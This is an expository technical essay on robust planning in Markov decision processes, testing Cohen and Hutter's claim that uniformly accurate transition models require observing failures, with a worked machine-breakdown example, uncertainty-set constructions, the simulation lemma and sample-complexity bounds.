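# Uniformly accurate transition probabilities in robust planning, and the exploration they require

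## Robust planning and the objection that failures must be seen first

Robust planning is the part of decision theory about choosing actions when the model of their consequences may be wrong. A planner has estimates, usually from data, of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Ordinary planning treats these estimates as true and looks for the best course of action, while robust planning looks for the one that does best under the worst errors the estimates could plausibly contain. Operations researchers studied versions of the problem in the 1970s. It took its present form when *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed how to solve it efficiently.

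Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, objected that robust planning needs a model that is approximately right everywhere, and that nobody can get such a model without first observing the failures the robust plan is meant to prevent. If they are right, robust planning protects against a disaster only after somebody has been through it. Whether they are right depends on what "approximately right everywhere" means, so the definitions come first.

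### Decision processes and the value of a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes someone making repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ over the next state for each state-action pair. Together, these distributions form the transition kernel $P$. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

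A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its discounted value from a starting state $s_0 = s$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{P}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big],$$

which is the total reward the policy earns on average, with a reward $t$ steps away counting for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

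In a small example, a machine is either Working or Broken. While it is Working, its operator can run it slow, for a reward of 0.6 per step and no risk, or fast, for a reward of 1 per step and a probability $p$ that the machine is Broken at the next step. Broken is permanent, and the only action there is to wait, for a reward of 0 per step. The discount factor is 0.95.

Running slow forever is worth $0.6/(1-0.95) = 12$. Running fast pays 1 now and, with probability $1-p$, leaves the operator where he started, so its value $V$ satisfies $V = 1 + 0.95(1-p)V$, or

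$$V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.95(1-p)}.$$

That is 20 if $p = 0$ and 10.26 if $p = 0.05$. Fast and slow are equally good at $p$ of about 0.035. So the right choice turns on one entry of the kernel, and a difference of a few percentage points in that entry reverses it. (Cohen and Hutter multiply all values by $1-\gamma$ so that they fall between 0 and 1. On their scale slow is worth 0.6. Nothing else changes.)

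### Planning against the worst kernel

The operator does not know $p$. What he may have is an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of transition kernels that he treats as possible. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst of them:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{U}}(s) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P}(s).$$

A robust planner picks the policy that maximizes this number. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe this as a game in which the agent chooses actions to raise the reward and an adversary, usually called "nature", chooses the kernel to lower it.

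Suppose the operator believes only that $p$ is at most 0.05. Fast is then worth 10.26 in the worst case and slow is still worth 12, so the robust choice is slow. If he can narrow the range to $p \le 0.03$, the worst case for fast rises to 12.74 and the robust choice is fast. Robust planning therefore accepts a known chance of permanent breakage if the expected reward is high enough, and it becomes more cautious as the range of probabilities it must allow for widens.

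*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the robust value is a lower bound on the true value, which is the protection the method offers. The bound holds provided the true kernel lies in the uncertainty set. An operator who wrongly believes that $p \le 0.03$, when it is really 0.05, will run fast because he expects a guaranteed value of 12.74, but he will collect 10.26.

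Nearly all of the workable theory adds one more assumption, rectangularity: the worst case can be chosen separately for each state-action pair. Formally, the set is a product of smaller sets, $\mathcal{U} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{U}_{s,a}$. The assumption would fail if, say, slow running also carried a small risk and the operator knew it to be exactly a tenth of the risk of fast running, because nature could not then set one number without setting the other. With rectangularity the best robust value $V$ satisfies a recursion,

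$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{q \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V(s') \right],$$

which is the ordinary equation of dynamic programming with a small worst-case problem inside it. Iyengar proves that the recursion gives the robust value. He also shows that, as long as the agent sticks to one fixed rule, it makes no difference whether nature picks the kernel once and for all or picks afresh at every step. In the machine example this is easy to see: against a rule of always running fast, nature's best move is the largest allowed $p$, every time.

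Rectangularity keeps the computation tractable. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time when the uncertainty sets are convex and rectangular, but is NP-hard in general when they are not rectangular. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui claimed robustness "at practically no extra computing cost", which is fair for the uncertainty sets they studied. Cohen and Hutter object to what collecting the data requires, not to the computation.

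There are two ways to read an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a recent introduction, includes every kernel that is plausible given the dataset. An earlier paper of the same name by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) similarly derives a confidence region from an observation history. Sets of this kind shrink as data come in. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead draws a set of prescribed size around a "nominal" kernel and lets the actual kernel lie anywhere inside it. For example, a machine may behave differently on the factory floor than in the workshop, and more workshop testing won't remove that difference. The objection applies to both readings, since data determine the width of the set in the first and the location of its centre in the second.

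### Three standards of accuracy

Cohen and Hutter's objection hangs on the word "uniformly", and several other things could pass for an accurate model. Write $\hat{P}$ for the estimated kernel. For each state-action pair, measure the error $e(s,a)$ by the total variation distance between the estimated and the true distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For running fast it is simply $|\hat{p} - p|$. Then an estimate can be accurate in these senses:

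- Uniform: the largest error over all state-action pairs, $\max_{s,a} e(s,a)$, is small.
- Average: the mean of $e(s,a)$ over all pairs is small, whatever happens at any single pair.
- On-policy: the errors are small where the agent actually goes. One way to write it is $\sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, e(s,a)$, where $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends at each pair.

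Suppose an operator has only ever run the machine slow and estimates $\hat{p} = 0$ for fast, when the truth is 0.05. His estimates for the example's other two state-action pairs, slow and waiting while Broken, are exactly right. His uniform error is 0.05, and his average error is about 0.017. If the machine were one component of a plant with a thousand state-action pairs, all the rest estimated perfectly, his average error would be 0.00005. His on-policy error is zero, because his estimates are exact for the policy he has been following. But if he plans with these estimates, he will switch to fast, expecting 20 and getting 10.26, which is worse than what he got by running slow.

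Researchers use all three standards, for different purposes. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which learns robust models from experience, reports model error as an average over transitions. *κ-Explorer* (2026), a method for learning a whole kernel by acting in the environment, targets the worst expected error over pairs and considers only policies that explore every pair. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), by Tarbouriech and colleagues, compares the average and the worst case and finds drawbacks in both. The worst case is harder to optimise, and it can waste effort, because an agent trying to reduce the maximum error may spend most of its time on a pair with very noisy outcomes and no importance. In a large MDP, reducing the error everywhere may also take a prohibitive number of samples. So even people with no special worry about failure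 states consider uniform accuracy a demanding requirement.

Cohen and Hutter use on-policy accuracy as the standard in their own theory. They prove that their agent's predictions about the consequences of its own behaviour converge to the truth, and they extend the result to any other policy that the agent imitates often enough. They do not prove this for actions that the agent never takes.

### What Cohen and Hutter wrote

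Cohen and Hutter raise the objection in a few lines of their paper's related-work section, where they compare their own agent with earlier attempts at caution. Their agent is an idealised learner that plans against the worst of the world-models it still considers plausible and can hand decisions to a human mentor. Some earlier approaches guard against the worst possible outcome, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They describe the work of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui as closer to theirs, because it considers the worst case only within some tolerance for error.

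They grant that approximate transition probabilities at first seem like something an agent could learn from limited observation. But they object that the MDPs in this literature are "assumed to be *uniformly* approximately known". Uniform knowledge takes exploration, and in fact it "requires observing every 'failure' state that the robust policies are supposed to avoid".

Their own agent does not operate in a finite MDP. Its world-models may depend on the entire history of interaction, and they remark that in a complex environment one hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. From that viewpoint, it seems strange to assume a table with an accurate entry for every state. In the same passage, they also object that a finite-state Markov model cannot represent novel kinds of failure. This objection would hold even if exploration had no drawbacks. The operator's list of states includes "broken"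 before any machine has broken, but a failure that nobody thought to list appears in none of his kernels, however wide the uncertainty set. Some robust algorithms require even more foresight. Suilen and colleagues note a common assumption, especially where the goal is to reach some target state, that all kernels in the set agree about which transitions are impossible. The operator would then have to know in advance that running the machine fast can break it, and be unsure only how often.

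The complaint about exploration packs three claims into one sentence:

1. Robust methods assume a kernel that is uniformly accurate.
2. Getting uniform accuracy takes exploration.
3. That exploration has to include every failure state.

Each could be false while the others are true. Whether robust methods assume uniform accuracy depends partly on the paper. Nilim and El Ghaoui derive one of their models from a "controlled experiment" that starts from every state in turn and counts the transitions. For the machine, this would include starting it in the Broken state, which is what the objection describes. Iyengar supposes only a historical record of states, actions and next states. He gives each state-action pair its own set of possible transition probabilities, which can be wide when the pair has few observations. His recursion holds for sets of any size, but that does not settle how useful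 the resulting plan is when some of the sets are huge.

Accurate transition probabilities also do not require the agent itself to explore if the samples can come from elsewhere. They might come from old records, as in Iyengar's case, or from a generative model, usually a simulator, which returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair queried. Somebody still had to learn enough to build the simulator, so the objection can be raised again there.

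The objection gets its force from the claim about failure states, which is ambiguous. "Observing a failure state" can mean seeing the machine go from Working to Broken, or sampling what happens after it is Broken. These transitions belong to different rows of the kernel. The chance of breaking is in the row for running fast, which can be estimated by running working machines fast and counting how often they break. At $p = 0.05$, a machine lasts 20 fast steps on average. What happens after a breakdown is in the row for waiting while Broken, which can be sampled only by observing a broken machine.

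Taken literally, uniform accuracy covers both rows, but ignorance of one can hurt the robust planner more than ignorance of the other. Suppose the operator knows nothing about what follows a breakdown except that rewards are never negative. The worst case is that the machine stays Broken and earns 0 forever. This is also the truth, so his ignorance doesn't make his plan any worse. If instead he knows nothing about how often fast running breaks the machine, the worst case is $p = 1$. Fast is then worth 1 against 12 for slow, so he will never run fast, however safe it really is.

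## Why robust planning wants small errors at every state and action

How much a poorly known row of the kernel worsens a robust plan depends on how the planner computes the plan.

### Robust dynamic programming step by step

Suppose the operator has a record of past runs. Robust dynamic programming turns it into a plan as follows.

1. For each state-action pair, he counts how often each next state followed and divides by the total. This is his estimate $\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)$.
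2. Around each estimate he puts a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ of distributions that he is still prepared to believe.
3. He starts with a guess $V$ at what each state is worth. For each pair, he finds the member of the set with the lowest expected $V$ at the next step, discounts that figure and adds the immediate reward.
4. In each state he takes the result for the best action as the new $V(s)$. Then he goes back to step 3, and repeats until the values stop changing.

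One pass through steps 3 and 4 is called a backup. Step 3 is easy if the sets are balls in total variation distance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen and colleagues, gives the procedure, which is to sort the possible next states by value and move as much probability as the radius allows from the best ones to the worst one. If the operator has never seen a breakdown and allows a radius of 0.05 for running fast, nature moves 0.05 of probability from Working to Broken.

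Say he allows 0.05 for fast and 0.005 for slow, and starts by guessing that every state is worth 0. The first backup gives 1 for fast and 0.6 for slow, so Working is worth 1. The second raises its value to 1.90. Fast remains the better choice for 24 backups, because losing the machine matters little while its estimated value is low. Once the value of Working passes 9.36, slow is better, and the value settles at 10.96. Iyengar proves that the values always converge. Each backup multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of guesses by at most $\gamma$, so a backup can leave only one set of values unchanged.

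Rectangularity lets the planner do step 3 one pair at a time, solving a small problem over a single distribution for each pair instead of searching through whole kernels. If the choices were linked, these separate worst cases might not fit together in any kernel the operator thinks possible. With rectangular sets, the extra computation is modest. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states and ten actions, robust value iteration at a 95% confidence level took 8.84 seconds, compared with 4.74 for ordinary value iteration, and both needed about 150 backups.

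The drawback of rectangular sets is that the plan guards against combinations of errors that could not occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, call these sets "quite conservative" for this reason. In their alternative, every row of the kernel is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, or factors, and only the factors are uncertain. If the factors vary independently, the planner can still find the best robust policy efficiently. In their numerical examples, this policy did better than one built on sets that are rectangular by state, both in the worst case and under the estimated kernel.

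A mixture of this kind fits the machine if slow running carries exactly a tenth of the risk of fast running. Dividing any upper limit on the fast risk by ten then gives an upper limit on the slow risk, even if nobody has ever run the machine slow. For example, a limit of 0.05 for fast running gives a limit of 0.005 for slow running. So not every state-action pair needs its own data. But this requires knowing the ratio, and the standard methods don't use such knowledge.

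### Where the sets come from

The founding papers all derive their uncertainty sets from data and need data about every state-action pair, though this requirement takes different forms.

Iyengar assumes that the true kernel does not change over time, and he builds his sets from the historical record described earlier. He measures the distance between distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy,

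$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{q(s')},$$

and lets $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ contain every $p$ for which $D(p \,\|\, \hat{p}_{s,a})$ is below a threshold. The threshold is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by $2n_{s,a}$, where $n_{s,a}$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the record. Iyengar doesn't say who chose the actions in the record, or why. But the count sits in the denominator, so for a pair that never occurs the formula gives neither an estimate nor a threshold. The chi-squared approximation is also a statement about large counts.

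His numerical tests provide ample counts of this kind. They use randomly generated processes in which every state can be reached from every other, and estimate the probabilities from one simulated path of $100|S|^2$ steps. With 100 states, this is a million steps, or ten thousand visits per state on average.

Nilim and El Ghaoui start from the controlled experiment described earlier. For each action, they keep every transition matrix under which the observed counts are likely enough. They set the cut-off by resampling the data or by a large-sample approximation. The resulting set is not rectangular, because the cut-off limits the total misfit across all rows. A matrix that fits badly in one row has to fit well in the others. To get a set for a single row, they assume that all the other rows fit perfectly, so that row can have all the permitted misfit. When the planner then treats the rows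 as independent, nature can use the full permitted misfit in every row at once. The enlarged set is at least as likely as the original to contain the true matrix, but its worst case is worse.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem work from a single continuous history in the 2013 journal version of *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Wiesemann explains the construction in his lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*. The planner starts with a structural set, which contains the kernels consistent with what he knows before seeing data, such as which transitions are possible or which probabilities must be equal. He then keeps only the kernels under which the observed history is likely enough. As the history grows, the chance that the remaining set contains the true kernel approaches a level chosen in advance, and the set shrinks towards that kernel.

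This theorem requires the policy that produced the history to visit every state-action pair infinitely often as the history grows. No policy can do that in the machine example, because the machine never returns from Broken to Working. The theorem also requires the true kernel to lie in the relative interior of the structural set, away from its edges. If the structural set allows the risk of slow running to be anything from 0 to 1, and the true risk is 0, the true kernel is on an edge and the condition fails. To meet the condition, the operator would have to know beforehand that slow running is riskless and fast running is not.

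Cohen and Hutter are therefore mostly right about where these papers get their kernels. A history that visits every state-action pair infinitely often includes the failure states, as does the controlled experiment. But whether robust planning needs such data depends on how errors in the kernel cause errors in value.

### How errors in the kernel become errors in value

The standard result, the simulation lemma, bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two transition kernels that are close at every state-action pair. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh (2002). A version for known rewards between 0 and 1 takes a few lines to derive.

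Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest L1 distance between $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and $\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)$ over all pairs. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance. Fix a policy $\pi$, and write $V$ for its value under $P$ and $\hat{V}$ for its value under $\hat{P}$. Each value equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value at the next state. The rewards cancel when one equation is subtracted from the other, which leaves

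$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\right] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right]\hat{V}(s'),$$

with $a = \pi(s)$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ in any state. The first term is then at most $\gamma\Delta$ in size.

For the second term, note that $P$ and $\hat{P}$ both sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from $\hat{V}$ changes nothing. All values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the constant is the midpoint of that range, no value is further than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from it, and the second term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Hence $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, or

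$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters the error bound twice because a single wrong transition can lose all the remaining reward, and one can occur at every step.

This limits the error in valuing one fixed policy, but a planner also uses the estimates to choose a policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under $\hat{P}$ and $\pi^*$ the best under $P$. In the worst case the estimates undervalue $\pi^*$ by $\Delta$ and overvalue $\hat\pi$ by $\Delta$. The planner can therefore lose up to twice the bound:

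$$V^{\pi^*}_P - V^{\hat\pi}_P \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the loss is 38. No policy can have a value above 20, so this guarantee is uninformative. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the operator needs $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0026 at every state-action pair. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0001.

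*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the classical bound behind these severe numbers. Its bound is tight, including the constants, and grows less than proportionally with the transition error.

For known rewards, a bound of this kind follows from running the two models side by side. If the total variation error is at most $e = \varepsilon/2$, the two runs can share their random outcomes so that they part ways with probability at most $e$ at each step. Until they part they earn the same, and afterwards the difference is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up over the possible moments of parting gives

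$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-e)\right)}.$$

At $e = 0.05$ this bound is 9.74, while the classical bound is 19. The value of fast running falls by exactly 9.74, from 20 at $p = 0$ to 10.26 at $p = 0.05$, so the machine is a worst case for the lemma and no smaller bound could hold for every MDP. But the improvement over the classical bound is mostly at large errors. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the permitted $\varepsilon$ rises only from 0.0026 to 0.0027.

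A particular problem can tolerate larger errors than the bound allows, because an error matters only if it changes the choice of action. If the operator knows the slow row exactly, he never loses more than 1 from an error of up to 0.0067 in his estimate of $p$. That is an L1 error of about 0.013, five times what the general guarantee allows. He can calculate this tolerance only because he knows every other number in the problem.

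The lemma takes the maximum over all pairs because the planner doesn't know in advance which pairs his policy will use. He picks the policy that looks best, and it may look best because of an error in its favour. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also gives a version of the lemma without the maximum. Its bound has one term for the learned model's bias and another for the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. For an operator who has always run slow and is considering running fast, the bias term can be zero while the divergence term is as large as possible.

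### Valid sets and useful sets

Unlike the planner discussed so far, a robust planner does not trust his estimates. He gets two things from his uncertainty set, and they have different data requirements.

The first is the guarantee, explained earlier, that the robust value is a lower bound on the true value if the set is valid, meaning that it contains the true kernel. This holds for every policy and every valid set, however large, and does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a pair that nobody has tried, the operator can let $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ be the set of all distributions over the listed states, which is always valid and requires no observations.

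Validity needs some care when the sets come from data, because Iyengar's confidence level applies to only one row. If the errors in different rows are independent and each row has a 95% set, the probability that all 100 rows lie in their sets is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Containing the true kernel is sufficient for a lower bound but not necessary, because too much pessimism in most rows may make up for too little in a few. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) therefore defines the right set as the smallest one that still guarantees that the robust solution is a lower bound.

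The second thing the planner wants is a good policy, and here the size of the set matters. Let $\pi_R$ be the robust policy and $\mathcal{U}$ a valid set. Then

$$V^{\pi_R}_P \;\ge\; V^{\pi_R}_{\mathcal{U}} \;\ge\; V^{\pi^*}_{\mathcal{U}}.$$

The first inequality is the guarantee. The second holds because $\pi_R$ has the highest robust value of all policies. So the robust policy falls short of the best one by at most $V^{\pi^*}_P - V^{\pi^*}_{\mathcal{U}}$, the amount by which the worst case understates the value of $\pi^*$. If every set is an L1 ball of radius $\rho$ that contains the truth, no member is further than $2\rho$ from the truth, and the simulation lemma puts the shortfall at no more than

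$$\frac{\gamma\,\rho}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the same expression as for the planner who trusts his estimates, with $\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$. A robust planner also needs an accuracy of about 0.0026 to guarantee a loss of at most 1 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Pessimism gives him a lower bound he can rely on, but by this measure it does not reduce the accuracy he needs.

The shortfall of the robust policy depends only on the uncertainty sets at the state-action pairs that $\pi^*$ uses, so wide sets elsewhere don't weaken this guarantee. A planner who trusts his estimates, however, is exposed to errors at any pair they might lead him to choose.

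In experiments, robust plans have done well even at accuracies where the general bound guarantees little. Iyengar simulated stopping problems, in which the planner decides at each step whether to continue or to stop and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy gave up about 15% of the value under the estimated kernel, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few states. Nilim and El Ghaoui report that in a path-planning problem, a robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time even when they had only a crude guess of the level of uncertainty.

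Wiesemann gives an example with an explicit failure, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A run ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. A policy planned on a fine grid of 50,625 states lasted 32.67 seconds per run. With estimation errors in the model, the policy from ordinary planning lasted 4.68 seconds and the one from robust planning 15.76. When the error came instead from a coarser grid of 10,000 states, they lasted 2.45 and 15.77 seconds. Robust planning recovered a good part of the lost time, but in both cases its policy lasted less than half as long as the original.

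Cohen and Hutter claim that robust methods assume uniformly accurate transition probabilities. The lower bound on a policy's value doesn't require this, since an uncertainty set can contain the true probabilities even at a state-action pair where the planner has no data. The claim is roughly true of near-optimality in the classical theory, which can't guarantee a nearly optimal policy without small sets at all the pairs that might matter. But their objection is about avoiding failure, and a planner could avoid failure with a policy that is far from optimal. Whether it does depends on which uncertainty sets it uses.

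### Choosing a set when nothing has failed yet

Suppose running the machine fast breaks it with probability 0.05, and the operator has run it both fast and slow without a breakdown. He therefore estimates the breakdown probability as 0 for both actions. The true value of running slow is 12 and the true value of running fast is 10.26, so he should run it slow. The table shows his choice under several uncertainty sets.

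| Uncertainty set | Worst case for fast | Worst case for slow | Choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only next states already seen | 20 | 12 | Fast | 10.26 |
| Radius 0.05 for both actions | 10.26 | 6.15 | Fast | 10.26 |
| Radius 0.05 for fast, 0.005 for slow | 10.26 | 10.96 | Slow | 12 |
| All distributions for fast, radius 0.005 for slow | 1 | 10.96 | Slow | 12 |

(The radii are in total variation distance, so 0.05 means a probability of breaking of up to 0.05.)

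The set in the first row is invalid because it leaves out the true kernel, so the operator makes the same mistake as an ordinary planner despite using robust planning.

With a radius of 0.05 for both actions, the set is valid and the guarantee of 10.26 holds exactly, but the operator still makes the wrong choice. A common radius gives both actions the same worst-case risk of breaking the machine, and running fast earns more until it breaks. At any common radius, the worst-case value of running fast is five-thirds that of running slow, so the operator still runs fast when the radius is larger.

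Narrowing the set for slow changes the decision. With a radius of 0.05 for fast, he chooses slow once its radius is below about 0.0089. So he needs good evidence about the safe action, which can come from runs in which nothing fails. In the last row of the table, he has never observed a failure, has no usable evidence about fast, and has a largest error over all pairs that could hardly be greater, yet he still chooses correctly. He is right partly by luck, though. If the true risk were 0.01, fast would be worth 16.81, and he would pass it up for 12.

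The invalid set in the first row results from using the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the candidate distribution $p$ first and the estimate $\hat{p}$ second. Iyengar's sets limit this divergence, $D(p \,\|\, \hat{p})$. If the estimate gives Broken a probability of 0 and the candidate gives it a positive probability, the ratio $p/\hat{p}$ is infinite. The divergence is then infinite too, so no finite threshold admits the candidate. In Iyengar's solution of the inner problem, the worst distribution is the estimate with each probability multiplied by some positive factor, so any outcome with zero probability in the estimate also has zero probability in the worst distribution.

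The operator's confidence set for running fast therefore contains only $p = 0$ until he sees a breakdown, at any confidence level. If the true risk is 0.05, twenty fast steps pass without a breakdown 36% of the time. In those cases the nominal 95% confidence set excludes the true risk, and the resulting plan is to run fast.

Reversing the arguments gives $D(\hat{p} \,\|\, p)$, which Wiesemann lists as Burg entropy. A next state with an estimated probability of 0 contributes nothing to this sum, so a candidate distribution can give it positive probability. Doing so increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for the next states that were observed. For a machine that has never broken, a candidate with probability $p$ of breaking has divergence $-\log(1-p)$, so a threshold of 0.0513 admits every $p$ up to 0.05. The likelihood regions of Nilim and El Ghaoui take this form, and so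 does the historical part of the set that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also offer a model with the arguments in Iyengar's order. They require its reference distribution to be positive everywhere, but their example is the maximum likelihood estimate, which is positive everywhere only if every possible next state has already occurred. A possible repair comes from another of their models, which combines the counts with a prior distribution and so in effect adds imaginary observations to the real ones. If the operator includes an imaginary breakdown, his reference probability for Broken is no longer zero, and either order of the arguments will admit failures. The results then depend a good deal on the size of the imaginary count, which no data support.

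Total variation balls admit unseen next states without any such help. Iyengar introduces an L1 set as a looser approximation to his relative-entropy set, to make the computation easier. For a machine that has never broken, the approximation is safer than the original, because it contains distributions in which the machine can break. (Balls of this shape cause trouble of their own for a planner who must learn by acting in a training environment.)

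None of these sets protects against a failure that nobody listed, an objection Cohen and Hutter also raise against finite models. If the operator's list contained only Working, "all distributions" would be a single distribution, and his most pessimistic plan would be to run the machine fast and expect 20. He can protect himself against unforeseen failures by adding a state called "anything else" with a reward of 0 forever, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards cannot go below 0. But every action, including slow running, might then lead to "anything else", so he again needs a narrow set for the action he hopes is safe.

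## How many samples each action needs, and what failure-free data can show

The operator can choose well while knowing nothing about fast running, as long as he has good evidence about slow running. To find out how much data that takes, theorists usually start from a generative model, which lets them sample any state-action pair without first having to reach it and without damaging a machine. In the university lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson calls this the most favourable way to collect data. An operator who learns on real machines cannot expect to need fewer samples, because a generative model can be used to simulate any run of the real machine.

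### The cost of a uniformly accurate table

Suppose the operator samples one state-action pair $n$ times and uses the observed frequencies as his estimate. Let $S$ and $A$ now stand for the numbers of states and actions. The usual bound on the L1 error of such an estimate, which *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) calls Weissman's inequality, implies

$$\Pr\left( \sum_{s'} \left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \ge \varepsilon \right) \le 2^{S} e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

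Jamieson derives a bound of this form by assigning a plus or minus sign to each next state and adding up the signed errors. The L1 error is the largest total that any choice of signs can produce. For a fixed choice, the total is the gap between the average of $n$ independent numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far such averages stray, limits the chance of a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more to $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^S$ choices of signs, so adding their separate chances, a step called a union bound, limits the chance of an L1 error of $\varepsilon$ or more to $2^S e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$.

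A second union bound, over the $SA$ state-action pairs, covers the whole table. All the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of samples per pair satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left( S \ln 2 + \ln \frac{SA}{\delta} \right).$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 15,660 samples per pair and 6.3 million in all. Most of that comes from the number of possible next states, because the term $S \ln 2$ is 69.3 and the logarithm that covers all 400 pairs is 9.0. If every pair could lead to just two next states, $S \ln 2$ would fall to $2 \ln 2$, and about 2,100 samples per pair would be enough.

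But an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is much too large for the guarantees in the previous section, where the simulation lemma required about 0.0026 to keep the loss in value below 1 at $\gamma = 0.95$. The sample count grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it rises to about 23 million per pair, or 9 billion for the table.

Most of this sample requirement comes from sampling error rather than a loose inequality. If the 100 next states are equally likely, the average L1 error after $n$ samples is close to $\sqrt{2S/(\pi n)}$. Reducing that average to 0.0026 takes 9.4 million samples per pair, even without a guarantee against unlucky samples. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) tightens the bounds, but no inequality can remove the error itself.

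### Why a good plan needs fewer samples

A planner who wants a near-optimal policy needs far fewer samples. Suppose the machine has a Broken state and 99 working states that differ only in the colour of a warning light. The operator would need many samples to learn how often each colour follows each action. But all 99 states are worth the same to him, so mistaking one colour for another cannot affect his plan. He needs only the average value of the next state, a single number for each state-action pair.

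Jamieson turns this into a proof. Let $V^*$ be the optimal value function of the true process. The error in the estimated optimal values depends on the data through

$$\sum_{s'} \left[ P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) \right] V^*(s'),$$

the gap between a true average and a sample average. $V^*$ does not depend on the samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. The union over $2^S$ choices of signs disappears, and only the union over the 400 pairs remains. To estimate the optimal values within $\varepsilon$, the planner needs a total number of samples of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now an error in value. The corresponding rate for the uniformly accurate table is $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$.

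Using an inequality based on the variance instead of the range also removes one factor of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the number of samples needed. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range, allows for the largest possible spread of next-state values, up to 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$, at every step. The spread cannot be that large at every step, because the total reward can vary by at most 20, so its variance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

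The planner also uses the same samples twice, once to estimate the kernel and again to pick a policy. The value of the chosen policy then depends on the samples, and a bound for a fixed quantity no longer applies to it. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, deal with this by analysing an auxiliary process in which one state is absorbing and has a fixed value. The values in that process don't depend on the samples drawn at that state. They show that a planner who estimates the kernel and plans as if the estimates were true needs a total of order

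$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

For a loss of 1 in the example, this is 3.2 million samples, or 8,000 per pair, before constants and logarithms. The comparable figure for the full table is 6.4 billion. The logarithm in the theorem is about 12 here, so if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the 3.2 million would become about 36 million.

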